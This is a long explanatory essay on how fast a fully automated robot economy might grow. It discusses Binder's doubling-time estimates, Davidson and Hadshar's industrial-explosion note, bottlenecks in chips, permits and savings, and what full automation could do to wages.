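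The figures for materials and equipment are the best-supported part of this calculation because they come from what real factories buy and own. The costs of robots and computing are forecasts. The calculation also assumes that each industry can expand in proportion with the rest, and a single table entry may combine simple equipment with equipment that only one company knows how to make. In the two-industry economy, a shortage of imported control chips could stop growth even though the chips weigh almost nothing, and an industry average could hide that dependence.

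Binder regards his rates as conservative because American manufacturers chose their methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast episode from July, he argues that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. A factory built to last 50 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because after ten years it would be one of a thousand factories. A factory that cost half as much and lasted ten years would be a better use of the steel.

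### Waiting for the buildings

The rates in the table assume that new equipment starts work as soon as it is made. In practice, steel and concrete may sit in a half-finished factory for a year. Today this costs little, since at an interest rate of 5 percent, a two-year wait adds about 10 percent to the cost of a building. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have gone into machines that more than doubled in number over those two years.

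For an economy with one good, the correction is simple. If equipment starts work *L* years after someone makes it, the growth rate solves

*g* × e^(*gL*) = *g*₀

where *g*₀ is the rate without any delay and e^(*gL*) is how much the economy grows while the equipment waits. If *g*₀ is 0.79 and the wait is half a year, *g* is about 0.59. Binder's full model gives almost the same answer, 0.58, when both buildings and equipment wait half a year. The correction is larger for fast economies, since they lose more by waiting, so a faster machine gains less than it would without the delay.

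The average wait is only about half the construction time, because builders use some materials at the start and others just before they finish. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock might take three to six months. In his final figures, however, he assumes a year of construction for buildings, which means an average wait of six months, and a one-month wait for equipment. These waits, together with more expensive ore and energy, reduce the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. The rate is 0.45 at current use, a doubling time of about a year and a half, and 0.95 at the theoretical maximum, a doubling time of about nine months.

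These final figures assume the central costs of robots and computing. Using the tenfold costs in the one-good formula, with a half-year wait for everything, gives a rate of about 0.38 at emergency use and a doubling time of 1.8 years. Long construction times would slow growth more. If the wait were about five weeks for equipment and two years for buildings, which means four years of construction, the central rate at emergency use would fall to 0.48 before allowing for more expensive ore and energy.

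### How much gets reinvested

People who own a machine economy will want to consume some of its output. Binder estimates how much with a standard rule from the economist Frank Ramsey, in which the best growth rate is (*r* − ρ)/η. Here *r* is the maximum growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If ρ is small, people reinvest a fraction 1/η of output. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, so people would reinvest between half and all of output. In Binder's example, this lowers the growth rate at emergency use from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, and output doubles every 2.2 years.

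Economists estimate η from how people respond to ordinary changes in pay and interest rates, and nobody has seen how people would behave with a return of 60 percent a year. They might see little point in having a tenth factory. Binder argues that competition would keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years. That gives governments a reason to reinvest even if their citizens would rather consume. This reason would disappear if one country or company controlled the machines everywhere. People might also discount the future heavily and consume more now if it looked dangerous.

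### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar doubling time by simpler methods. Its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, calls it a rough research note. The note divides the growth of physical industry into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, much like the ones with cameras and earpieces whom Cotra imagines. In the second, robots replace the people and build more robots and the factories that make them. In the third, very small machines build things almost atom by atom, and can copy themselves faster because they are small.

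They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI advice might double output by bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, and triple it by bringing ordinary firms closer to the best firms. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. The first two figures come from studies of real differences between workers and between firms, but a badly run firm cannot always copy the best one, because part of the best firm's advantage may be its location or customers. The workers would also need machines. In Binder's model, running every plant every hour of the week only slightly more than doubles the growth rate, so much of a tenfold gain would have to come from better methods or new factories.

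For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar start from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. The cost of robots and the time needed to build factories would lengthen this, but robot factories could shorten it by running day and night. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, and they estimate that it would be a year or less.

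Their other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn about $240,000, enough to pay for another robot in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes it, because the factory's owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, the owner would have to recover the cost in about one year. This and the extra cost of building factories quickly raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years. Cheap AI labour for design work might then halve that time.

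*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar calculation for a robot that earns $250,000 a year, costs $25,000 a year to run and pays for itself in less than six months. In a separate example, automated factories could double in number every two years, but only three-quarters of their output goes into new factories, so they would double about every two and a half years. Here too, doubling takes longer than the robot's payback time because the factories must also be reproduced.

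All of these calculations depend on the same kind of data, the value of equipment and what it earns. Binder also helped suggest the comparison of output with equipment to Davidson and Hadshar, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation. His version is much more detailed, since it follows each product's supply chain and includes the mines and power stations behind the factory. Davidson and Hadshar's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while their appendix ends with "a few years". As a historical check, they note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years, though the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

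Both estimates assume that every robot's earnings go into more robots. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson acknowledged that only about a fifth of output is reinvested today. If that continued, each doubling would take about five years instead of one.

### Doubling in weeks or days

The faster estimates come from assuming that robots keep getting cheaper to make. In many industries, costs fall by a similar fraction each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling, so about three doublings cut it in half. If halving the cost of a robot also halved the equipment and material needed to make it, the number of robots could double in half the time.

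Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they used learning curves from chemicals, energy, electronics and the economy as a whole. They guess that robots will double in number one to five times for each halving of cost. With three doublings per halving and a first doubling that takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. Any number of doublings would take less than six years in total. Growth would have to slow down eventually, so Davidson and Hadshar stop at about 100 trillion robots, their estimate of how many the Earth's sunlight could support. That is about 30 doublings from the 100,000 human-built humanoids they assume at the start.

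By the end of those 30 doublings, the doubling time would be a few days with the slowest learning curve, a few hours with the middle one and less than a second with the fastest. No factory could build a copy of itself in less than a second, so the fastest curve must fail long before then, and the others may too. Learning curves describe price data from real industries, but the longest ones cover far fewer changes in technology than this calculation needs. Prices also fall for reasons that would not help here. Halving the workers a factory needs saves money today, but would add little to growth in an economy where robots already do the work cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth in robots would also slow if factories or power stations got cheaper more slowly than robots.

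A LessWrong reader suggested that very intelligent AI would learn faster, so costs would halve after fewer doublings. Davidson replied that it might instead learn ten times as much from each robot, which would give one sudden improvement before progress returned to the old curve. Robots might then reach a given doubling time when there were 10 billion of them instead of 100 billion. Neither had data to settle the question.

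Biology also offers evidence. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double within days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Some bacteria take less than ten minutes, and duckweed, a small floating plant, takes less than two days. Davidson and Hadshar use the flies and rats because they have brains and can act on what they sense. They first described the resulting doubling time of days or weeks as an upper limit on speed. After readers objected that evolution need not have found the fastest design, Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. He added that a fly may be too simple to rebuild an economy, in which case the true limit could be slower.

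As with Cotra's bacteria-like machines, the fly analogy shows that fast copying is physically possible, but nobody knows whether engineers could build machines that copy themselves as fast as flies and make as many kinds of products as a factory. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls the last stage "atomically precise manufacturing", which nobody has yet achieved at a useful scale.

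Hanson's fastest forecast relies on another analogy, this time with history. His 1998 model has the economy growing 45 percent a year, which means doubling in a little under two years. In IEEE Spectrum, however, he looked at two earlier jumps in the world's growth rate. He estimated that farming sped growth up about 250-fold compared with hunting and gathering, and that industry sped it up about 60-fold compared with farming. He took the industrial economy to double roughly every 15 years, somewhat faster than it does today, so another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. This forecast extrapolates from only two cases and does not model how machines would make other machines. The growth rate before farming is also a guess, since hunter-gatherers left no records of output.

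If industry were fully automated, some data suggest that it could double about once a year, or every two years if there are delays and some output is consumed. Doubling in weeks or days would depend on technology that nobody has built, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Why economists forecast so little

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add a total of about 1 percent to American output over ten years. He judged that firms would find it profitable to use AI for just under 5 percent of the economy's tasks in that time, cutting the cost of those tasks by about 15 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent, and extra investment brings the total to about 1 percent.

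This arithmetic is consistent with Binder's. If machines do 5 percent of the tasks, the other 95 percent still need people, and building more machines soon runs into a shortage of workers. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023 for ten years. AI has clearly improved since then, but Acemoglu's estimate also depends on how quickly firms adopt it, and only about a fifth of American firms use it at all.

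Another objection, made in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, is that rich economies already struggle to grow by 3 percent a year, which makes much higher rates harder to believe. This is a fair warning about forecasts based on a few years of progress in AI. It is weaker against Binder's calculation, because a shortage of workers is part of why rich economies struggle, and his premise removes that limit. The same essay still expects AI to accelerate science and technology greatly.

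The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines, and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. American farming grows far more food than it did when it employed a large part of the workforce, yet it now produces less than 1 percent of GDP. Machine industry could likewise double every year while GDP grew more slowly, because GDP also counts haircuts, concerts and other things people would still do for each other.

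That difference cannot explain the whole gap. Even if people reinvested only a fifth of output, as they do today, a machine industry that could double in one year with full reinvestment would double in five, growing about 15 percent a year. Anyone who accepts full automation and still expects growth of a few percent has to explain what would slow it that much. Binder therefore reads the low forecasts as predictions that full automation won't happen, and concedes that those predictions may be right. Vasco Grilo (2026), in a note on the July podcast, similarly thinks Binder has shown that such growth is possible, but that his analysis gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

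## What would slow the building of a robot economy

A machine industry that doubled every year or so would consist mostly of construction, metals and machinery, unlike any existing economy. Primary metals, for example, make up 0.6 percent of American output but would make up 6.7 percent at the maximum growth rate. Even if AI and robots could do every job tomorrow, the country would have to enlarge the industries that supply all the others before it could grow that fast.

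### The first few doublings

To estimate how long that would take, Binder uses a simpler set of tables with 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment which industries receive new equipment, and no industry can produce more than its existing equipment allows. People keep consuming what they consume now, so nobody has to become poorer to pay for the robots.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because they are so small today that diverting a few resources to them makes a large difference. Construction takes longer. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large industry and a power station needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

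| Output of utilities compared with today | Free labour, current equipment use | Central costs, current equipment use | Central costs, emergency equipment use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The cost of robots and computing makes little difference, but running plants around the clock nearly halves the time to the first doubling. By the third doubling, the economy is growing at nearly the maximum rate these methods allow. The number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and, under emergency use, reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

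The figures in the table assume that new equipment starts work at once and that people reinvest everything above today's consumption. If equipment instead waits an average of half a year and people reinvest half of output, the first doubling at emergency use takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With a wait of a year and 30 percent reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent barely speeds up growth, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

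Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts wouldn't speed construction up much either. The United States has roughly $50 trillion worth of them, but people are using most of it, and much of it is in houses, shops and hospitals, which are of little use for making steel. Even if demolition recovered every beam and motor intact, it would save a few months at most.

The model is optimistic about the start because its planner knows from the first day which robots to build and never builds the wrong factory, whereas real investors would hesitate and make mistakes. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machine tools and construction crews, so that prices of physical goods would rise for a while and more people might work in factories. However, the economy will probably be partly automated before AI can do every job, which would shorten the transition. Binder also holds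 production methods fixed. A later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how much faster growth could be if factories dropped equipment needed only for human workers and copied the best existing plants.

Growth also depends on the source of the electricity. At emergency use, before allowing for construction delays, the long-run growth rate is 0.79 a year with today's mix of fuels. It falls to 0.50 if nuclear plants supply everything and to 0.45 if solar panels with four hours of battery storage do, even at the prices forecasters expect for 2030. The doubling time would be about a year and a half instead of eleven months. A reader objected that four hours of storage would not supply power reliably, and Binder agreed, so the solar growth rate is probably too high.

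### Chip factories

An average over 71 industries can hide a shortage of one product, and semiconductors are the most likely case. One reader of the first instalment of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of the process. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that an industry can make up for long lead times by being bigger. The reader still doubted that extra spending could speed up such a complicated industry, but accepted that the trouble might come at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

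Binder's answer suits an economy that already has a chip industry of the right size. It is weaker for the years spent building that industry, and he said he had not examined the question in detail. The machines that print the smallest patterns on chips all come from one Dutch company, ASML, which sold 44 of them in 2024. To sell ten times as many, it would need its mirror and laser suppliers to expand too. Another reader pointed out that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in large numbers. That would help with motor controllers and sensors, though probably less with the chips that run the AI.

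How much the supply of chips would slow the build-out depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight chips could replace about 130 workers. Replacing all 160 million or so American workers would then take about 1.2 million servers, or 10 million advanced chips. Chip makers already sell several million a year, so chips would not hold the build-out back for long. But Carlsmith's range for the computing power of a brain is so wide that the true requirement could be a hundred times larger. Replacing the same workers would then take a billion chips, and the rest of the build-out would go only as fast as new fabs were added. Binder accepts that a very large requirement could slow growth a lot, but expects the requirement to shrink quickly, since the cost of running AI at any given level of ability has been falling fast.

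### The jobs that machines can't do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make the best-known argument against very fast growth. Production consists of many tasks, and doing more of one rarely makes up for doing less of another. For example, a car with a cheaper engine still needs brakes. As machines make some tasks very cheap, output increasingly depends on the tasks that improve slowly, which economists call weak links.

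In their model, machines do a share β of the tasks and people divide their time among the rest. A number σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. It is 0 if they can't at all, and below 1 if they are hard to interchange. Even with unlimited machines, output can then rise to no more than

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ))

times what people would produce if they did every task themselves. If machines do 95 percent of the tasks and σ is 0, the ceiling is 20. If σ is 0.5, it is 400. As long as people have to do anything essential, there is a ceiling, and growth beyond it has to come from making people better at their remaining tasks or automating those too.

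Jones and Tonetti fit a model of this kind to economic history. They find that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth came from moving more and more tasks to the machines. In their model, fixing the set of automated tasks sharply reduces productivity growth, even though the machines keep improving. When they project automation forwards, growth accelerates, but remarkably slowly.

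Binder replies that the ceiling is high enough not to matter for a long time. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could leave the other 19 and do only that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of people. This calculation assumes that σ is 0, the least favourable case. He expects machines to have learned the last task by then. He also limits the argument to physical production. Doctors, waiters and lawyers may be weak links in GDP, but a factory that builds robots doesn't need them. His conclusions differ so much from Jones and Tonetti's mainly because they study the gradual automation of the whole economy, while he assumes AI that can do nearly everything and considers only the industries that make machines.

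In the fifth instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder takes the occupations that a fast-growing machine economy would need and divides their work into tasks, using the US government's database of what each occupation does. More than half of the tasks, mostly record-keeping and coordination, either would be unnecessary without people or could be done remotely. Another 6 percent involve operating machines such as cranes, 8 percent involve inspecting and measuring, and 33 percent are manual work that takes movement and dexterity. Half of that manual work is in factories and about a third is outdoors. The remaining 18 percent of it, or 6 percent of all the labour, is installation, maintenance and repair, which he considers the hardest to automate.

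He guesses that if everyone tried to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of the work. Examples are joining connectors that the worker can't see and routing floppy cables, which almost all makers of wiring still do by hand. Better design could remove some of this work. Equipment could come in modules that slide onto locating pins and plug themselves in, and a faulty module could go to a workshop for repair. But that helps only with new equipment, and someone would still have to maintain the old plants during the build-out.

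The twentyfold ceiling would fall only to about 17 if people kept all of the installation and repair work. It depends more on everyone whose job disappears moving into the work that remains. If only a quarter of them did, because the rest retired, lived too far away or stayed in jobs such as nursing, the ceiling would fall from 20 to just under 6. AI instructions through an earpiece would make the move easier, but probably not for people who are physically unable to do work such as climbing pylons.

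The economy would also reach the ceiling soon. Growing twentyfold takes a little over four doublings, or about six years at emergency use with no construction delays. Robots would have that long to learn the most awkward repairs, or longer if other things slowed growth. Lee, who thinks robots will need decades, would expect them to miss that deadline. An economy 20 times as large as today's would still be an enormous change, even though it would not be self-sufficient.

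Binder's argument fails for tasks that extra workers can't speed up. Concrete takes weeks to reach full strength, and testing whether a gearbox lasts three years takes three years unless engineers can find a reliable shortcut.

### Building the robots

In 2025 Epoch AI studied the supply of parts for humanoid robots and found that manufacturers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million of these robots a year by 2030, given a sudden, very large increase in demand. The study also found that output of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months at its fastest.

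Production in 2026 is far below that range but growing quickly. By Counterpoint's count, makers shipped 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months. If the last quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 55,000, three to four times the 2025 total. To reach 5 million in 2030, output would have to slightly more than triple every year for four years. To reach 15 million, it would have to quadruple every year. If output instead doubled every 10 to 16 months, makers would produce between 440,000 and 1.5 million in 2030.

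So the bottom of Epoch's range requires four more years like 2026. That is possible, but theme parks and shops won't buy millions of humanoids, so factories, which buy few now, would have to become the main customers. The makers assume they will. Figure and the American humanoid company 1X have opened plants that could each make about 10,000 robots a year, and they talk of 100,000 within a few years. Tesla talks of a million. Binder is sceptical of such plans, and notes that Tesla once promised 10,000 robots for 2025.

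Shortages of precise small parts and strong magnets could slow the building of robots. Raw materials and ordinary factory space are unlikely to be a problem, since fifteen million humanoids of 70 kilograms each would weigh about as much as 700,000 cars, and the world makes around 90 million cars and other vehicles a year. The scarcer parts are particularly the gears and screws that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong push. Companies can build more gear factories once they are sure of selling the robots, so this shortage depends mostly on whether the robots become good enough to buy. China makes most of the world's strong magnets, and in 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on them were affecting Tesla's humanoid.

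### Permits and rivals

Governments could also slow the build-out, either deliberately or by leaving existing rules in place. *Weak point in most important century full automation*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives the example of AI systems that can design and run experiments but can't get regulatory clearance for them. Clearance would then limit the pace, and displaced workers could do little to speed it up. Power stations and transmission lines need many permits, and electricity is already the slowest part of Binder's transition.

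Binder thinks regulation will slow the building of a robot economy but is very unlikely to stop it. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industry, and therefore far more weapons. Even if the two countries agreed to give them up, they would have to stop every other country as well, and a country that broke the agreement would be much richer within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, similarly argue that rival countries would compete for the military technology that cheap physical labour makes possible.

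The incentives Binder describes are real, but two things weaken his conclusion. First, he says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but it would need advanced chips, and the few companies that make them and their tools are easy to find. Second, the United States has already restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, and in 2026, as Binder mentions, it briefly put export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, within days of its release. A handful of governments acting together could probably delay the spread of robot industry for years, but not forever, since other countries would try to build their own chip plants.

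A country that delayed would also fall behind less at first than Binder suggests. He writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, which is true once growth is at full speed. During the transition, electricity output takes 2.4 years to double in the best case in the table, so a country that waited two years would still have more than half of its rival's power supply, though it would be further behind in machinery and robots. Governments would have the most room for caution early on, when they would also know the least about the risks.

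In a Forethought podcast, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in building up physical industry, and whether one could lose the race to develop very capable AI but still win the industrial race. Such a state could probably override local objections to a power line more easily than a democracy.

### Whose savings pay for it

Someone has to pay for the robots before they earn anything. Part of that money now comes from workers' pensions, bank deposits and shares, and it would shrink if workers lost their wages to robots. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff modelled this in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), in which smart machines replace young, unskilled workers but make older, skilled ones more productive. The young earn less, so they save less and learn less. The next generation starts with fewer machines and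 fewer skills, and can end up poorer than its parents. Sachs and Kotlikoff also showed that taxes and transfers between generations could leave every generation better off.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, published this month, Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman ask when automation stops needing workers' savings. Their model has three inputs: capital *K*, such as buildings and ordinary machines, human labour *L*, and artificial labour Λ, the AI systems and robots that do people's work. Machines do a share β of the tasks. Leaving out a term for AI that makes human workers more productive, the two kinds of labour combine into

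*M* = ((1 − β)*L*^ρ + βΛ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and output is *Y* = *K*^α × *M*^(1 − α). Here ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily artificial labour replaces human labour, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. The rest goes to human and artificial labour. If *q* is artificial labour's part of that, its owners receive (1 − α)*q* of output and workers receive (1 − α)(1 − *q*).

Workers and the owners of capital and artificial labour each save a fixed fraction of their income. "Breakaway" happens when the owners' savings cover the full cost of replacing worn-out capital and AI systems, maintaining AI's abilities and automating further tasks at some minimum pace. In an invented example, α is 0.3, owners save 40 percent of their income and workers save 10 percent.

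| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial labour's part of labour income (*q*) | 20% | 40% |
| Output | 100 | 98 |
| Income of capital and artificial labour | 44 | 56.8 |
| Wages | 56 | 41.2 |
| Owners' savings | 17.6 | 22.7 |
| Workers' savings | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Cost of continuing to automate | 20 | 22 |

In the paper's model, the owners' savings at first fall 2.4 short of what further automation needs, so it can continue only with money from workers. After more automation the owners have 0.7 to spare, even though output has fallen. Automating another task lowers output when there is still too little artificial labour to do it well. Automation can therefore start to pay for itself by making the economy more productive, or simply by moving income from workers to owners.

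An economy that has reached breakaway can fall back out of it if a further step of automation raises the cost of continuing by more than it raises the owners' savings. In the simplest version of Edhan and Hellman's model, the cost of automating at a given pace is proportional to 1/(1 − β), where β is the share of tasks that machines do. That cost is ten times as high when machines do 95 percent of tasks as when they do half. The last tasks could therefore be the most expensive to automate as well as the hardest. Edhan and Hellman allow for a slower pace near the end, which would keep the cost down.

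Adding artificial labour always increases the owners' savings. Its effect on workers' savings depends on how easily it replaces them. Total wages fall if the elasticity of substitution, which measures this, is above 1/α, and rise if it is below. With α at 0.3, the threshold is about 3.3. The farm robot is a perfect substitute for workers, so its elasticity is infinite and total wages fall. Investors who expect workers' savings to run out may also start to rely on them less while they are still useful.

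Breakaway is different from self-sufficiency. Owners could finance all further automation while people still did essential work, or machines could do all the work while new factories still depended on people's savings. Edhan and Hellman put no real numbers into their model, so it can't be used to predict when breakaway would happen or to determine whether some industries have already reached it. Companies do pay for much of their investment out of profits, which suggests that workers' savings may matter less than they do in the model.

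Binder has a simple calculation that helps to judge how strong this brake is. Suppose investors put a fraction *s* of national output each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate *g*. If producing a dollar of output a year takes *k* dollars of equipment, the sector becomes as large as the rest of the economy after

ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)/*g*

years. Take *g* as 0.6 and *k* as 3. If *s* is 13 percent, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, this takes about four and a half years. If *s* is 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve and a half. Cutting the outside money by more than 99 percent adds only eight years, because the sector soon earns far more than anyone is putting in.

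Finance matters much more when machines are slower. If *g* were 0.1, the same two levels of investment would give 12 and 57 years. A shortage of savings could therefore hold back a robot industry that barely covered its costs, but would hardly delay one that grew as fast as Binder expects.

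## What happens to wages when machines can do every job

On the invented farm, nobody would pay a person more than a robot cost, so the wage fell from 6 tonnes of grain to 2. Most real workers have avoided such a fall because machines do only some jobs, and people who lose their jobs can usually find others. If machines could do every job, there would be no other jobs to find, and the price of an hour of machine work would limit everyone's pay.

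### What an hour of robot work might cost

Binder's cost assumptions in *The AI Industrial Explosion* allow a rough estimate of the ceiling on wages. His robot body costs $30,000 and draws about a kilowatt. His $425,000 server does about 30 times as much computing as Carlsmith's estimate for one human brain, so it could run 30 robots at once. Binder doesn't state how long either lasts, but if both run nonstop for five years, each works 43,800 hours.

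| Item | Calculation | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot body | $30,000 over 43,800 hours | $0.70 |
| Electricity | 1 kilowatt at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour | $0.10 |
| Computing | One thirtieth of $425,000 over 43,800 hours | $0.30 |
| Total | | $1.10 |

A person who earned $1.10 an hour for 2,000 hours a year would make $2,200, or about $6 a day. That is about twice the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, so it might keep one person fed, but it wouldn't pay the rent in an American city.

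Nobody has yet shown a robot that lasts five years at work, never stands idle, or does everything a worker does. The estimate also leaves out repairs, supervision and the return investors expect. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Cost of work that takes a person an hour |
|---|---|
| None | $1.10 |
| The robot does half as much per hour as a person | $2.20 |
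| The body costs $100,000 | $2.70 |
| Investors expect a return of 60 percent a year | $3.30 |
| The robot works 2,000 hours a year | $3.40 |
| The body lasts one year | $3.80 |
| Control takes 100 times as much computing | $33 |

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8 percent of the current wage, or $2.40 an hour for someone who earns $30.

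The assumptions can also be wrong at the same time. A $100,000 robot that lasted one year, worked 2,000 hours and did half as much per hour as a person would cost about $100 for each hour of human work it replaced. Today's robots are probably closer to that than to $1.10. Figure's robots at the BMW plant, for example, worked only about 1,250 hours in 11 months.

The assumption about the price of the robot's body is the closest to being met. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Western makers still spend $90,000 to $100,000 on each pilot robot. 1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month, which would be 68 cents an hour if the robot never stopped, but nobody has shown that it can replace a full-time housekeeper. William Blair, an investment bank, expects the cost of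 operating humanoids to fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s, less than a third of the $30 an hour that Binder's worker costs.

The assumption about how much computing a robot needs matters most, because Carlsmith's range is so wide. If a robot needed 100 times his central estimate, it would cost more than the worker it replaced, and wages would be safe until computing got cheaper, as Binder expects it will.

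### Can machine work stay expensive?

The cost of a robot limits wages only once there are enough robots. While robots were scarce, their owners could charge just under $30 an hour for them, and people would earn nearly as much as before. But at that price, a robot and its computing, which together cost about $44,000, would bring in about $260,000 a year, so investors would build more as fast as they could.

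In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases an argument about the whole economy on a conflict between two principles that economists usually trust. The first is that when the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do, so labour keeps its value in the long run. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, factories expand and the product eventually gets cheaper. A package of chips, electricity and robots that could do everything an ambitious person does would be both labour and a manufactured product, so the first principle implies that it should stay expensive and the second that it should become cheap.

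If machine work is expensive, manufacturers profit by making more of it, and if it is cheap, entrepreneurs profit by finding new uses for it. Supply and demand therefore both keep rising, and the price at any moment depends on which is growing faster. Byrnes concludes that output would grow by far more than 100 percent a year. Most economists reject growth rates like that, but he thinks they can do so only by denying either that high prices would increase the supply of machine work or that low prices would increase demand for it.

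This is a good reason to distrust anyone who assumes both cheap robots and unchanged wages, but it doesn't settle which side of the race wins. Byrnes leaves that question out of his main argument, though he guesses that the computing and electricity for a superhuman AI would cost well under 10 cents an hour, less than a third of the computing cost in the table. Binder's build-out has about 20 million robots after four years, compared with about 160 million American workers. Machine work could therefore stay expensive for some years after robots became good enough to replace people, and wages might hold up during that time.

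One reader objected that "expensive" and "cheap" mean nothing without a comparison, and that workers would be better off if an hour of their work bought fewer computer chips but more food and clothing. This is right, and it changes what the $1.10 means, because robots would also grow the grain, bake the bread and build the houses, making those cheaper too. Wages would fall below subsistence only if people needed something that cheap machine labour didn't make cheap.

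### Wages before machines can do everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens to wages on the way to full automation. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes almost none, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal, even though people find it easy. As technology improves, machines can do tasks that need more computing, and only people can do the rest. As in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, doing more of one task rarely makes up for doing less of another.

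A small example with invented numbers shows how this affects pay. People supply 1 unit of labour, and a unit of capital does as much of an automated task as a unit of labour would. Let β be the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* the amount of capital. If σ, which measures how easily one task makes up for another, is 0.5, output is

*Y* = 1/(β²/*K* + (1 − β)²)

and the wage is *Y*² × (1 − β)², as long as labour is the scarcer of the two.

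| Tasks that machines can do | Wage with 4 units of capital | Wage with 9 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 1 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Wages rise at first because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which the economy needs more of. This is the weak-link situation that Jones and Tonetti describe. Wages then fall because people crowd into too few tasks. With 4 units of capital, the wage is back where it started once machines can do 80 percent of the work. Some people then return to automated tasks, where they earn the same as a machine.

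More capital delays the fall in wages. In the example, when machines can do 80 percent of tasks, wages are more than three times as high with 9 units of capital as with 4. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. But once machines can do every task, the wage in the example is 1 regardless of how much capital there is.

Machines will eventually be able to do every job if there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. If there is no limit and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh point out that the human brain has finite computing power, which favours a limit. In their simulations with full automation after 20 years or after 5, output grows about ten times as fast as it would on past trends, and wages collapse as the last tasks are automated. In another simulation, AI quickly automates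 a large block of work but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once the stock of machines has caught up with the automation.

The recovery matters for the next decade or two because AI could take over much office work long before robots can repair each other. A fall in wages during that period would not prove that they had fallen for good. The depth of the collapse in the simulations means less, because the model treats lorries, buildings, tools and robots as one kind of capital, while real workers use the first three and compete with robots.

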